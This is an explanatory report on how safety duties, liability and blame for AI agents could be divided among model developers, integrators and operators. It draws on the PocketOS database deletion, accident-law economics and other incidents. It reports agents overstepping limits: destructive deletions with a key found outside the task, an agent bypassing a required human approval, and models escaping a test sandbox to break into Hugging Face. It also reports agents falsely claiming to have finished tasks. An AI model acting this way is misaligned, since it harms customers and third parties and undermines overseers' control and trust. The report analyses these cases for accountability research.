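# Dividing safety accountability for AI agents among model developers, integrators and operators

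## Who builds and runs an AI agent, and what can each be accountable for?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions, such as running code or making purchases, toward a goal someone sets. Several firms are usually involved: one trains the model, another builds the agent around it, and a third uses the agent in its own business. If the agent then wipes a customer's records or pays the wrong supplier, each firm can say with some truth that the failure lay elsewhere. Legislatures faced a similar problem with construction projects, which involve a client, designers and several contractors, and some responded by specifying in law which safety duties each party owes. Whether that approach suits AI agents depends on who the parties are and what each of them controls.

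### What an AI agent is

An AI agent can act on its own output, whereas a chatbot produces text and a person decides what to do with it. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* lists searching files, writing code, using login keys and contacting outside services among the things an agent can do for its user.

Between March and May 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, convened more than twenty members of the country's legal community to discuss who is responsible for AI agents. The resulting paper, *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), identifies the features of agents that matter for liability. Autonomy is the degree to which an agent runs without human involvement between the instruction and the outcome. Planning means breaking a goal into smaller tasks and changing course when an attempt fails. The agent acts through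 tools, which are software the model can call, such as a web search or a database command.

A large language model, an AI model that generates text, does the agent's planning and may produce a different plan each time it receives the same request. The agent's tools usually follow fixed rules, so a rule built into a tool, such as requiring a second person's approval for any deletion, holds whatever the model plans. An instruction in the model's prompt works only if the model follows it.

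The person who gives an agent a task sets the goal and lets the agent choose how to reach it. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) call the choice of goal "goal autonomy", which only the human user has, and the choice of method "solution autonomy", which the user hands to the agent. The agent can therefore respond to a harmless request with a harmful method that nobody asked for.

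### The parties

The group behind the Singapore paper included staff of OpenAI, Google and Meta, as well as practising lawyers and academics. The paper's main text names seven types of party, and an annex splits them into nine. The annex is a working document, not an agreed position, but it is useful here because it lists what each party controls and does not control, and where that party might go wrong.

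The model developer trains the underlying model. It selects the training data, tests the model for safety, builds in limits on unsafe output and states the model's intended uses. It knows more than anyone else about the model's general weaknesses, but it does not control how others adapt the model or what they ask of it. Its power to intervene later depends on how it distributes the model. A developer can cut off a customer if it runs the model on its own computers, but not once it has released the model for download.

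Tool providers write the software that lets an agent affect other systems. This software is often an API (application programming interface), a set of commands that one program uses to operate another. The tool provider sets access controls and usage limits, and can require confirmation before a dangerous command runs. It does not know when or why an agent will call the tool. IMDA's list of errors includes granting more authority than a task needs.

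A platform provider offers a place to build agents. It chooses which models and applications to host, sets the terms of use and secures the platform, but has little say over what customers build there. The annex also treats as a separate group the firms that supply or run the "orchestration layer", the software that passes a long job from step to step. A firm running that layer can pause a job or roll it back, but cannot change how the model behaves.

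The integrator builds the working agent from a model, tools, instructions and permissions. It writes the standing instructions that the model receives with every task, and it decides which tools the agent can use and when a human must approve its actions. It seldom trains the model. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, found that firms selling agents largely buy their models or derive them from open-source projects. But the integrator is often the first party able to test the assembled agent, since the model developer will not have tried its model with that mix of memory, tools and access to outside systems.

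An operator uses the agent for its own purposes. It picks the job, decides which data the agent may read, change or delete, and sets the procedures for human oversight. An operator that commissions a custom agent can also shape the design, while one that buys off the shelf mostly adjusts settings. Reed and colleagues observe that the party using the AI understands that use best but may not know about failure modes that firms further up the chain have already identified.

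The end user is the person who types the request, watches the agent run and approves its actions when asked. End users may be employees of the operator or private individuals at home. They can write a careless prompt or approve an action they should have checked, but they cannot fix a flaw in the agent's design.

A third party is someone who is harmed by an agent but has no contract with the firms behind it. Third parties choose none of the safeguards and, according to the annex, can do little except challenge a decision or seek a remedy afterwards.

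One organisation can hold several of these roles. A company that builds an agent for its own staff is both integrator and operator. Anthropic, an American AI company, trains the Claude models and sells Claude Code, a coding agent that runs on them. It was therefore both model developer and integrator when a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, an incident Fadilpašić (2026) reported in September in *'I broke something'*. IMDA suggests that more of the control may shift towards the model developer when agents are built on the most advanced models.

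Authors name the roles differently, and "deployer" is the most confusing term. In the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, a deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system, and a "provider" can be either a model developer or an integrator. A person using an agent for personal purposes is not a deployer. Reed and colleagues deliberately depart from the Act and use "deployer" for the firm in the middle that adapts a model for a specific use. Gabison and Xian borrow from the law of agency, in which a "principal" is the person who appoints someone else to act.

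| Role | IMDA | EU AI Act | Reed and colleagues | Gabison and Xian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Model developer | Provider | Developer | Model provider |
| Integrator | System provider | Provider | Deployer | Agent provider |
| Operator | Deployer | Deployer | User | Principal |

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental businesses to manage reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, which held its customers' live data. The founder, Jer Crane, published his account on the social network X the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

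The agent was Cursor, made by Anysphere and running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working on a routine task in a staging environment, a test version of the software kept separate from the live one. When it found a mismatch in its login credentials, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS's data. This required an API token, a string of characters that serves as a key. The agent found one in a file unrelated to the task and used it to send Railway a single delete command. The command took nine seconds to delete the volume, which held the production database.

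Crane had created the token so that PocketOS could add and remove web domains. He wrote that he had no idea it could also delete data, that Railway gave no warning, and that every Railway token carried full powers. Abdelwahab's reply for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, contradicts part of this. Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace or one project, and Crane's had the widest scope available. But Abdelwahab conceded that Railway's process for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious. The narrower tokens he describes also restrict where a token works, not which operations it allows, so Crane's complaint that he could not get a token for domains alone is still largely right.

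Railway's design also contributed. A customer who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to undo it, but the same command sent through the API took effect immediately. Crane also believed the backups were gone, because Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume deleted them, and the newest copy he could find was three months old. According to Abdelwahab, Railway kept separate disaster backups off site, and the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable on screen.

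On Saturday morning, travellers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that used PocketOS, and the firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. He wrote that more than thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

On Sunday Crane announced that the data was back. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that, according to Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, restoration took 30 minutes once the two were in touch. Abdelwahab said that PocketOS had all its data again, and *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) described the recovery as apparently complete. The lasting harm was therefore a weekend of disruption and emergency work,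 not the loss of three months of records that early coverage suggested. On 1 May Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) confirmed that deletions through the API now had the same 48-hour delay as those on its website.

The parties explained the event differently. Crane called it a Cursor failure, a Railway failure and a failure of backup design. He said he would write separately about Anthropic's responsibility as the maker of the model. Cooper told Leib that a "rogue customer AI" with a fully empowered token had called an old part of the API that lacked the delay. That wording treated the agent and the token as the customer's responsibility, though Cooper acknowledged the missing safeguard and said Railway had fixed it. In the first days, Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Anysphere or Anthropic, and Live Science was still waiting for Anthropic's reply.

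Anthropic was the model developer, Anysphere the integrator and PocketOS the operator. Railway is harder to place. It supplied the API that the agent called, which makes it a tool provider, but the agent used a key it had found and bypassed the connection that Railway designs for agents. In a hypothetical case that IMDA's group discussed, a cloud company counts as a third party if an agent hacks into its servers. The rental firms had a contract with PocketOS but, according to Crane, had no part in choosing the agent or the host. The travellers at the counter were clearly third parties.

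Public records classify the same firms differently. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* lists Cursor, Anysphere and Anthropic as developers, and PocketOS as both deployer and harmed party. It lists Railway's API as an implicated system but assigns no role to Railway itself. Leib's report for ABC News mistakenly described Cursor as Railway's product.

### Three senses of accountability

When people ask who was accountable for the PocketOS deletion, they may mean who had a safety duty, who is liable to pay, or who is morally to blame.

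A safety duty requires a party to take precautions before anything goes wrong, so a party can breach it without causing an accident. A builder who leaves a scaffold without a guard rail breaches the duty even if nobody falls. Each of the four firms had some precaution available on the morning of 24 April. Anthropic could have trained its model to ask before taking an irreversible step. Anysphere could have blocked destructive commands in software as well as forbidding them in written instructions, which, as Crane pointed out, are only advisory. Railway could have extended its 48-hour delay to the API, as it did within days. PocketOS could have kept powerful keys out of the agent's reach and stored a copy of its data with another company. The firms' duties could therefore differ and apply at the same time, though this list does not settle which precautions any of them had a legal duty to take.

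Liability is an obligation to pay for harm after it has happened. Crane wrote that PocketOS had contacted lawyers, and the size of any claim would depend heavily on the recovery. If Railway had kept no off-site copies, the same conduct by the agent and by PocketOS could have led to a far larger loss. Firms can shift liability among themselves by contract or pass the cost to an insurer, and the law sometimes imposes it on a party that did nothing wrong. Liability does not itself put a missing safeguard in place, although the prospect of paying may persuade a firm to add one.

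Moral blame is a judgement about how someone behaved, given what they knew and could have done, and it doesn't depend on a statute or court. Crane blamed his suppliers, but much of the online audience blamed Crane, according to *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*, Baba Aissa's (2026) report for the French news site Numerama. The headline quotes a verdict that it was entirely "this guy's" fault. If Crane truly did not know what the token could do, that counts in his favour when judging blame, but PocketOS may still have had a duty to find out.

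The agent itself cannot bear a duty or a debt. When Crane asked it to explain the deletion, it produced a list of the rules it had broken, including the sentence "I guessed instead of verifying." As Live Science noted, a language model generates such text from patterns in its training data and from the current conversation, though many news reports called the list a confession. Reed and colleagues warn that a model's plausible account of its reasoning has no necessary connection with the truth. The list is therefore weak evidence of why the deletion happened, and it does not compensate anyone. IMDA's paper likewise says that agents are not legal persons and that nobody can meaningfully hold them accountable for harm.

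## How can an agent's failure leave no one responsible?

An AI agent cannot answer for the harm it causes, so a person or firm must. A responsibility gap is a harm that no party has to answer for, either in principle or in practice. A gap in principle remains even when everyone knows the facts, because no one's conduct meets the usual conditions for responsibility. A gap in practice arises when someone was at fault but the victim cannot prove it or cannot collect compensation. IMDA's working group made a similar distinction between deciding who is to blame and finding out what happened. Better records can make fault provable, but they do not help if no party did anything wrong.

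### Many contributors

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the outcome. He argued for judging each official on his or her own contribution rather than concluding that nobody was responsible.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in an experiment with six AI agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to tools, memory and messaging services. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, a simulated computer that kept it away from the researchers' personal files. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to make them misbehave. The paper describes eleven cases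 of failure and several attempts that the agents resisted. Its aim was to show which failures were possible, so it does not estimate how often agents fail.

In one case, a researcher who did not own the agent asked it to keep a secret and then to delete the email containing the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting a single email, so it suggested resetting its whole email set-up. The researcher agreed, and the agent wiped the set-up from its own machine. The email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website, and the owner had to reinstall the software.

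Shapira and colleagues list five candidates for blame: the researcher who made the request, the agent, the owner who had not restricted access, the developers of OpenClaw and the model provider. They conclude that responsibility for agents is "neither clearly attributable nor enforceable under current designs". This case only partly supports them. The facts are available because they published the conversation, and each of the four human or corporate candidates could have done something differently, but there is no rule for weighing one contribution against another. Their discussion also overstates the loss by referring to the deletion of an "entire mail server".

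Contributions are harder to trace when one agent triggers another. In a different case, an agent gave a second agent, without being asked, a set of rules that an outsider could edit. If the second agent had then caused harm, its owner might never have heard of the outsider.

### Knowledge in one firm, control in another

Regulators usually assume that whoever carries out an activity knows its risks and can control them. Reed and colleagues argue that AI supply chains separate this knowledge from control, since the firm that knows how a model tends to fail may not be the one using it.

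Customers of HubSpot, an American business software company, build Breeze agents by filling in templates, and the agents run on OpenAI's models. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) calls the finished agent a joint product of the platform and the customer. HubSpot cannot anticipate every use, and the customer cannot inspect how the model works. Suppose OpenAI knew that a model sometimes confused two customers with similar names, but the business using it for refunds did not. The business could require a check before each payment, but it would not know why one was needed.

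Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh introduced the term "accountability horizon" for a related problem in *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023). A firm knows the suppliers and customers it has contracts with but sees little of the supply chain beyond them. An integrator may not know who prepared a model's training data, and the model developer may not know that the integrator's customer uses the agent to run a payroll. A firm that discovers a fault may therefore be unable to warn everyone who depends on its product.

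*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) gives a sense of how much of the supply chain any one firm cannot see. Starting from 36 large model providers, the researchers used an automated search to collect more than 13,000 public documents dated between November 2022 and October 2026. The documents named about 9,700 organisations, about 4,500 of them at least three times. These include investors, universities and public bodies, so the figure is not the number of firms behind a typical agent. The map also omits private deals. It can show that one firm supplies another, but usually not what the supplier disclosed about risks.

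### What agent makers disclose

Published safety information could help firms and customers see past the accountability horizon. Staufer and colleagues examined how much of it existed for 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. They recorded 45 facts about each agent from public documents, websites and demonstrations, and gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. The companies commented substantively on only four entries. The researchers did not test the agents.

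Eight of the 45 facts concerned safety, and the researchers found no public information for 135 of the resulting 240 entries across the 30 agents. Information was missing for 66% of entries for business platforms, 60% for agents that operate a web browser and 44% for chat products. Customers do much of the building on business platforms, so those with the most decisions to make often have the least published safety information.

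| Finding | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Maker discloses no internal safety results | 25 |
| No public information on testing by outsiders | 23 |
| No usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit | 12 |
| No documented guardrails | 9 |
| Published safety report on the agent itself, beyond its underlying model | 4 |

A missing entry does not prove that a firm did no testing, because some makers may keep their results private or share them with customers under a confidentiality agreement. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page nevertheless concludes that "no single entity bears clear responsibility" in this layered market. The Index can support that conclusion as a description of who can evaluate an agent, but it is weaker evidence about legal responsibility because it did not study how courts would treat each firm.

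### Failures that nobody foresaw

Each part of an agent can work as its maker intended while the combination causes harm. In the PocketOS database deletion, for example, the key and the delete command both worked, and the damage came from how the agent combined them. Reed and colleagues point out that this kind of risk may stay hidden until the customer starts using the finished system.

IMDA's group explored the problem through a hypothetical user, Alice, who tells her personal assistant agent to ask her before taking any high-impact action. The agent has to book a popular class at midnight, but the cloud service that stores her details is down for maintenance. The agent breaks into the service to get them, disrupting the cloud company's business and exposing other customers' files. Some of those customers become victims of identity theft.

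In this story, the browser tool correctly carries out the actions the model selects. The cloud company has taken standard security measures, and Alice has given a sensible instruction. The group thought that every party might have taken reasonable care and the harm could still have happened.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described this kind of gap in 2004, writing about machines that learn. He argued that if a machine's behaviour depends on what it has learned since leaving the factory, its maker and operator may be unable to predict or control it, and it would then be unfair to hold them responsible. Most current agents learn little or nothing permanently while at work, but they choose their own methods, which creates a similar difficulty. A member of IMDA's group described a real case in which an agent had fixed a software bug but needed the head of engineering's approval to release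 the fix. The head of engineering was off work in another time zone, so the agent found a way round the approval step and released the fix.

A regulator might treat the agent like an employee or a machine that the firm chose to use. Reed and colleagues reply that legal responsibility for human agents and faulty machines also has limits, which depend on what was foreseeable and what precautions the firm took. They still want the regulated user to be primarily responsible, with developers and integrators answering for the risks they create.

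### Fault without proof or payment

Sometimes a firm has been careless but holds the evidence itself. A victim may need the integrator's code to show that an approval step was faulty, and the integrator can withhold it as a trade secret. Getting it through a court takes time and money. Faults in the model are also hard to prove, because nobody can trace them to a line of code. IMDA's paper notes that no definite number of training examples makes a model "properly trained", so even an expert with full access may struggle to say what the developer should have done.

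Logs would help, but they are not always available or reliable. Staufer and colleagues found that 10 of the 30 agents they studied provided detailed records of their actions, while another six showed only summaries of their reasoning. For many business agents, the researchers could not tell from public information whether anyone could monitor individual runs. The agent's own report is a poor substitute for logs, since Shapira and colleagues saw agents report finishing tasks when the state of the computer showed otherwise.

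Even a victim who proves their case may receive no money. Suppose a start-up with $50,000 in the bank sells an agent that sends $2 million of a client's payments to the wrong accounts. If the start-up is solely at fault and has no insurance, the client bears most of the loss. This risk is realistic because, as Reed and colleagues observe, the firms that adapt models for particular uses are often smaller than those that train them.

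### The moral crumple zone

A responsibility gap can be hard to notice because people still find someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator similarly absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the system and its makers. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The speed sensors iced over and the autopilot disconnected, so the pilots suddenly had to take control with unreliable readings. Much of the public discussion focused on the pilots' mistakes.

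An office worker who supervises an agent could end up in the same position. The worker may have to approve hundreds of actions a day, with a few seconds and a one-line description for each. IMDA's group acknowledged that meaningful human review becomes harder to sustain as agents get faster and their work more complex. For five of the 30 agents in the Index, users could not easily step in or redirect the agent until it had finished. Yet in the Alice example, the terms of use make Alice responsible for whatever the agent does.

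Blaming the nearest person can be fair. Many people online blamed Jer Crane for the PocketOS deletion. He did not ask for the deletion, but his company chose where to keep its keys and backups. Whether someone is a moral crumple zone depends on whether they had the time, information and authority to prevent the harm.

### The case for existing law

Most of IMDA's group thought that the common law, which judges develop case by case, could deal with many incidents involving agents. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) argues more fully, mainly about American law, that many legal scholars exaggerate how different AI is from earlier technology. Courts already deal with cases involving doctors whose patients might have died anyway, and products too complex for buyers to understand.

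Herbosch addresses the problem of unpredictable agents by looking at the decision to use one. A firm may not know what its agent will do next, but it knows that agents make mistakes. A court can therefore ask whether it was reasonable to rely on this agent for this job with this much supervision. A hospital that lets an unsuitable agent order drugs without checks has taken an unreasonable risk, even if nobody could have predicted which patient would get the wrong dose. On this account, a firm can be negligent without having controlled the agent's exact action.

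Negligence law supports this approach because courts usually ask whether the type of harm was foreseeable, not exactly how it happened. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a standard British authority, Post Office workers had left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an unexpected explosion burned him badly. The court held the employer liable because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. IMDA's group applied the same reasoning to a trading agent. The firm using the agent might never imagine that it would steal from other people's accounts, but the firm should foresee that it could cause financial loss.

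Much then depends on how broadly a court defines the type of harm. If the type is "financial loss", almost any firm using an agent for business could foresee it. If it is "loss from a break-in at a cloud company", Alice and the maker of her assistant have a much better defence. IMDA's group thought it arguable that the break-in was far out of proportion to the agent's ordinary tasks. Some members replied that everyone knows agents behave unexpectedly, so unexpected behaviour is itself foreseeable. According to the paper, this is still too vague unless someone can identify a particular type of harm. Singapore law also requires more than foreseeability. The victim must have a sufficiently close relationship with the firm, which strangers with files on the same server might lack.

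Herbosch's argument works best for agents with narrow jobs. He says current AI systems perform specific tasks, which makes their likely harms easy to identify. He accepts that this may change as agents become more autonomous. But the 30 agents in the Index already fit his description poorly, because Staufer and colleagues included only agents capable of general-purpose work.

Proving causation is the other weak point, as Herbosch also accepts. A victim normally has to show that the firm's carelessness more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose a carefully built agent makes two harmful errors in every thousand tasks and a carelessly built one makes three. Carelessness then accounts for one in three of the second agent's errors. If nothing distinguishes those errors from the others, each victim can show only a 33% chance that carelessness caused the harm, so every claim fails even though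 the firm's carelessness has harmed many people.

Some American courts avoid this result in medical cases by compensating patients for a lost chance of recovery. Herbosch suggests extending such rules to AI, or making the firm prove that it was not to blame. He also argues that reasonable care should include keeping good logs. Some members of IMDA's group thought courts could adapt to the problem as they have before, while others thought proof was far harder than in ordinary cases.

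He thinks courts can apply the principles of existing law to agents, but he also finds that existing law places too little liability on developers. When a developer has behaved reasonably, the victim may have to bear the whole loss.

### One firm in nearly every role

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. The models escaped the isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026) reported the break-in on 22 July. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to CBS News' *OpenAI says its technology, on its own, carried out "unprecedented" hack*. In its later technical report, OpenAI said that it had not intended the models' actions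 and that they were a by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test.

OpenAI had trained the models, set them up as agents and run them for its own purposes, so it was the model developer, integrator and operator, although another company had supplied some of the software in the test environment. Hugging Face did not have to work out which of several firms had chosen the model, the permissions or the task. OpenAI also had both the knowledge and the control, which are often split between firms in a supply chain.

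Foreseeability is less of an obstacle here than in Alice's case. A break-in is an obvious type of harm to expect from a test of cyberattacks, even if nobody predicted how it would happen. There had also been earlier signs of trouble. According to OpenAI, agents had communicated with one another in unexpected ways in May and caused an outage in early July. OpenAI also said the guardrails in its commercial products would have flagged the incident as unsafe, which suggests a precaution was available.

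Difficulties remain even when one firm is in charge. OpenAI held most of the evidence about the test, so outsiders depended heavily on what it chose to publish. The incident may still affect cases involving other firms. IMDA's group had discussed an agent breaking into a cloud company as a hypothetical only two months earlier, and after July it is harder for a firm to claim that nobody could have foreseen such a break-in.

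## Which divisions of responsibility give each party a reason to take care?

A firm that trains, builds and runs its own agent, as OpenAI did in the July 2026 incident, has a financial reason to be careful if it must pay for accidents, because it keeps the money it saves by preventing them. When several firms share the work, one may pay for a precaution while another gets the savings. The economics of accident law studies how legal rules change what each party gains from taking care.

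Economists in this field usually compare rules by adding spending on precautions to the expected loss, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. A 10% chance of losing $1,000,000 is an expected loss of $100,000. In *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, Shavell (2002) takes the aim to be the lowest total, which does not always mean the fewest accidents. Shavell mostly leaves fairness out of the calculation for convenience, but accepts that people care about it.

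### The cheapest cost avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of accidents should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent them at the lowest cost. When nobody knows who that is, *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) recommends putting the cost on the party best placed to find the cheapest avoider and pay it to act. With an AI agent, that party could be the integrator, which often deals with both the model developer and the operator, even if the developer or operator could fix the fault for less.

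Making the cheapest avoider responsible works well when one precaution by one party is enough. Shavell imagines a loss of 100 that the injurer can prevent by spending 10 or the victim by spending 20. If both spend, the victim's 20 is wasted, so the injurer alone should act. In the PocketOS case, Railway might be the cheapest avoider, since its 48-hour delay would have made the deletion reversible. But a delay on deletions would not protect against an agent that emails the same data to a stranger.

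Shavell warns that the idea "may be misleading" for accidents that both parties should do something to prevent. In his example of drivers and cyclists, an accident costs 100 and has a 15% chance of happening if nobody takes care, 10% if only drivers do, 12% if only cyclists do and 6% if both do. Care costs drivers 3 and cyclists 2, so the total cost of care and expected accidents is lowest, at 11, when both take care. If drivers had to pay for every accident in full, cyclists would have no financial reason to be careful, and the total would be 13.

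### Two firms that can each reduce the risk

The same reasoning applies to the developer and operator of an agent. Suppose the agent has a 10% chance of exposing third parties' private files during the year, which would cost those people $1,000,000. The developer can spend $20,000 on training and testing to cut that chance by 4 percentage points, and the operator can spend $15,000 on staff checks to cut it by 3 points.

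| Who takes care | Cost of care | Chance of failure | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | 10% | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Developer only | $20,000 | 6% | $60,000 | $80,000 |
| Operator only | $15,000 | 7% | $70,000 | $85,000 |
| Both | $35,000 | 3% | $30,000 | $65,000 |

The figures are invented. The example assumes that each firm knows them, decides separately and tries to minimise its own expected costs. It also assumes that each firm either takes its precaution or does not, that neither firm's choice changes how well the other's precaution works, and that the people whose files are at risk cannot protect themselves. For now, it also assumes that each firm can afford to pay $1,000,000 and that a court can see who took care.

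If the developer bears the whole loss, it spends $20,000 on precautions to avoid $40,000 in losses. The operator doesn't spend $15,000 on its own precautions because it pays nothing after a failure, and the total cost is $80,000. If the operator bears the whole loss, only the operator takes care, and the total cost is $85,000. Holding only the developer responsible is therefore the better of these two options, but it still costs $15,000 more than getting both firms to take care.

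### Splitting the loss

In this case, no fixed split of the loss makes both firms strictly better off taking care. The developer's care costs $20,000 and reduces the expected loss by $40,000, so the developer gains from taking care only if it bears more than 50% of the loss. The operator's care costs $15,000 and reduces the expected loss by $30,000, so the operator would also have to bear more than 50%. At a 50:50 split, each firm is indifferent between taking care and not.

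If the developer's precautions cost only $10,000, both parties would have a reason to take care. With a 40% share of responsibility, the developer would save $16,000 by taking its precautions. The operator, with the other 60%, would spend $15,000 on its own and save $18,000.

When firms split the loss from an accident, each has too little reason to take care. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied groups that produce a joint result. If nobody can see how hard each member works, pay can depend only on the result, and members are tempted to free ride. The same happens with safety. At the best level of care, the last dollar a firm spends reduces the expected loss by one dollar. A firm that bears half the loss gets back only 50 cents, so it stops spending earlier. To have the right incentive, each firm would have to bear the whole loss, which is impossible if their payments have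 to add up to the loss.

Holmstrom solves this by dropping that last requirement. In the example, the law could make each firm pay $1,000,000 after a failure, with half the money going to the victims and half to the state. The developer would then save $40,000 by spending $20,000, and the operator would save $30,000 by spending $15,000. Nobody would have to work out who had been careless. But the two firms together would face $95,000 in expected costs from an agent whose real cost is $65,000, so they might abandon a useful product. They would also have twice as much reason to hide a failure. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, notes that Holmstrom's solution does not generally work when team members dislike risk.

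### A stated duty for each firm

The extra payment is unnecessary if a court can see what each firm did. Suppose the law states which precaution each firm must take, and a firm that alone breaches its duty pays the whole loss. If the operator is careful, a careless developer expects to pay $70,000, while care would cost it $20,000. If the developer is careful, a careless operator expects to pay $60,000, while care would cost it $15,000. Both therefore take care, and the total falls to $65,000.

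The firms would not both stay careless either. If they did, they would share an expected loss of $100,000, and either firm could avoid its share by complying. With an equal split, the developer would spend $20,000 on care to avoid a $50,000 liability. However the law divided the loss, at least one firm would gain by complying, which would leave the other as the only firm in breach.

Kornhauser and Revesz (1998) reach the same result in *Joint Tortfeasors* for two firms that dump waste at one landfill. Both firms comply if the law sets their limits correctly and, when only one firm exceeds its limit, makes that firm pay for all the extra damage. If that firm pays only in proportion to its waste, it may dump too much, because nobody pays for the part attributed to the careful firm. Similarly, a careless developer in the agent example that had to pay only a quarter of the loss would expect to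 pay $17,500, which is less than the cost of care.

The duty also has to be set at a sensible level. If the law required a $90,000 precaution from the developer, the developer would rather breach the duty and expect to pay $70,000. If the law required too little, the developer would do only that much. Shavell adds that courts tend to exclude from the duty conduct they cannot check, such as how often a driver looks in the mirror. A court could establish that an operator's staff had to approve each file transfer, but it would struggle to tell how closely they read the requests. Strict liability, which makes a firm pay without proof of fault, avoids this problem for the firm that pays because that firm gains from every useful precaution, whether or not a court can check it.

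Even when both firms comply, a 3% chance of failure remains, with an expected loss of $30,000. Under a fault-based rule, the victims bear that loss. Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi (2016) argue in *Sharing Residual Liability* that the law can divide such a loss between careful parties without weakening their reasons to take care. That holds in this example, because even if the developer had to pay the entire remaining loss, complying would cost it $50,000, less than the $70,000 it would expect to pay if it did not comply.

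Who bears the remaining loss affects whether the firms use the agent at all. Suppose the agent is worth $50,000 a year to the two firms together. If they pay only for their precautions, they gain $15,000 by running it, but society is $15,000 worse off once the victims' expected loss is included. A rule that holds the firms liable only when they are careless would not discourage them from running it.

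### What records are worth

A stated duty works only if someone can prove a breach. Assume again that the operator is careful and that a developer that complies pays nothing. A careless developer can then expect to pay $70,000 multiplied by the chance that a court finds it at fault. It takes care only if that amount exceeds $20,000, so the chance must be greater than about 29%. For the operator, the threshold is 25%.

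Suppose the victims have a 20% chance of proving the developer's fault without good logs and a 60% chance with them. Without good logs, a careless developer expects to pay $14,000, so it stays careless. With them, it expects to pay $42,000, so it takes care. The total cost falls from $85,000 to $65,000. Good logs would therefore be worth keeping if they cost less than $20,000 a year, even though they do not prevent failures directly.

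The developer would not choose to keep logs, however, because it expects to pay $14,000 if it keeps none and is careless, and $20,000 if it keeps logs and therefore takes care. Shavell notes a similar problem with safety research, where a firm that starts to investigate a risk can create the evidence that it should have done more. This is a reason to let a customer or a legislature decide which records a firm keeps. Herbosch's suggestion that a firm might have to prove it was not to blame would also help, since a firm without records would then be in a weaker position.

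Records can protect careful firms as well. Suppose a court wrongly blames a careful developer after one in three failures. Care now costs the developer $20,000 plus an expected $10,000 in undeserved payments, so the developer has a financial reason to take care only if the chance of catching a careless developer exceeds 3 in 7, instead of 2 in 7. To clear itself, the developer would need its test results as well as a log of the agent's actions, because the log would not show how the developer had tested the model. Records of earlier incidents would help a court judge what each firm knew when it chose its precautions.

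People can disagree about blame even when the evidence is good. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), mock jurors divided fault among an AI system's developer, deployer and user, and some later changed their figures. One juror mainly blamed the user for a poor prompt but gave the deployer 10% for not expecting poor prompts. Two others increased the deployer's share, citing what "the developer" could have prevented, which suggests they had trouble telling the roles apart. A law that specified each firm's duties in advance would leave jurors less to decide.

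Uncertainty can also lead to too much care. Shavell describes a doctor who orders a redundant test because it leaves better evidence than listening carefully to a patient's heart. Similarly, an operator might add approval clicks that produce a tidy log but catch few mistakes.

Observing care directly may not be necessary. Holmstrom (1979) explained that complete monitoring would let a contract penalise the careless party, but that it is usually impossible or too expensive. *Joint Production in Teams*, a discussion paper from the Centre for Economic Policy Research, shows that several separate measures of the outcome can serve the same purpose. If two firms each control one kind of care, three measures are generally enough to design payments that give both firms the right incentive and still add up to the total being shared. By this reasoning, a log that separates the model's choice of action,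 the tool's response and the human approval is more useful than a note that the agent failed.

### Firms that cannot pay

A firm cannot lose more than it owns. If the developer in the example has $200,000, its expected payment for being careless is at most 7% of that, or $14,000, even if a court is certain to find it at fault. It would need assets of about $286,000 for care to be worthwhile, or about $571,000 if the chance of a finding of fault were only 50%. Poor evidence and limited assets therefore combine to weaken the incentive to take care, and a small integrator may face both.

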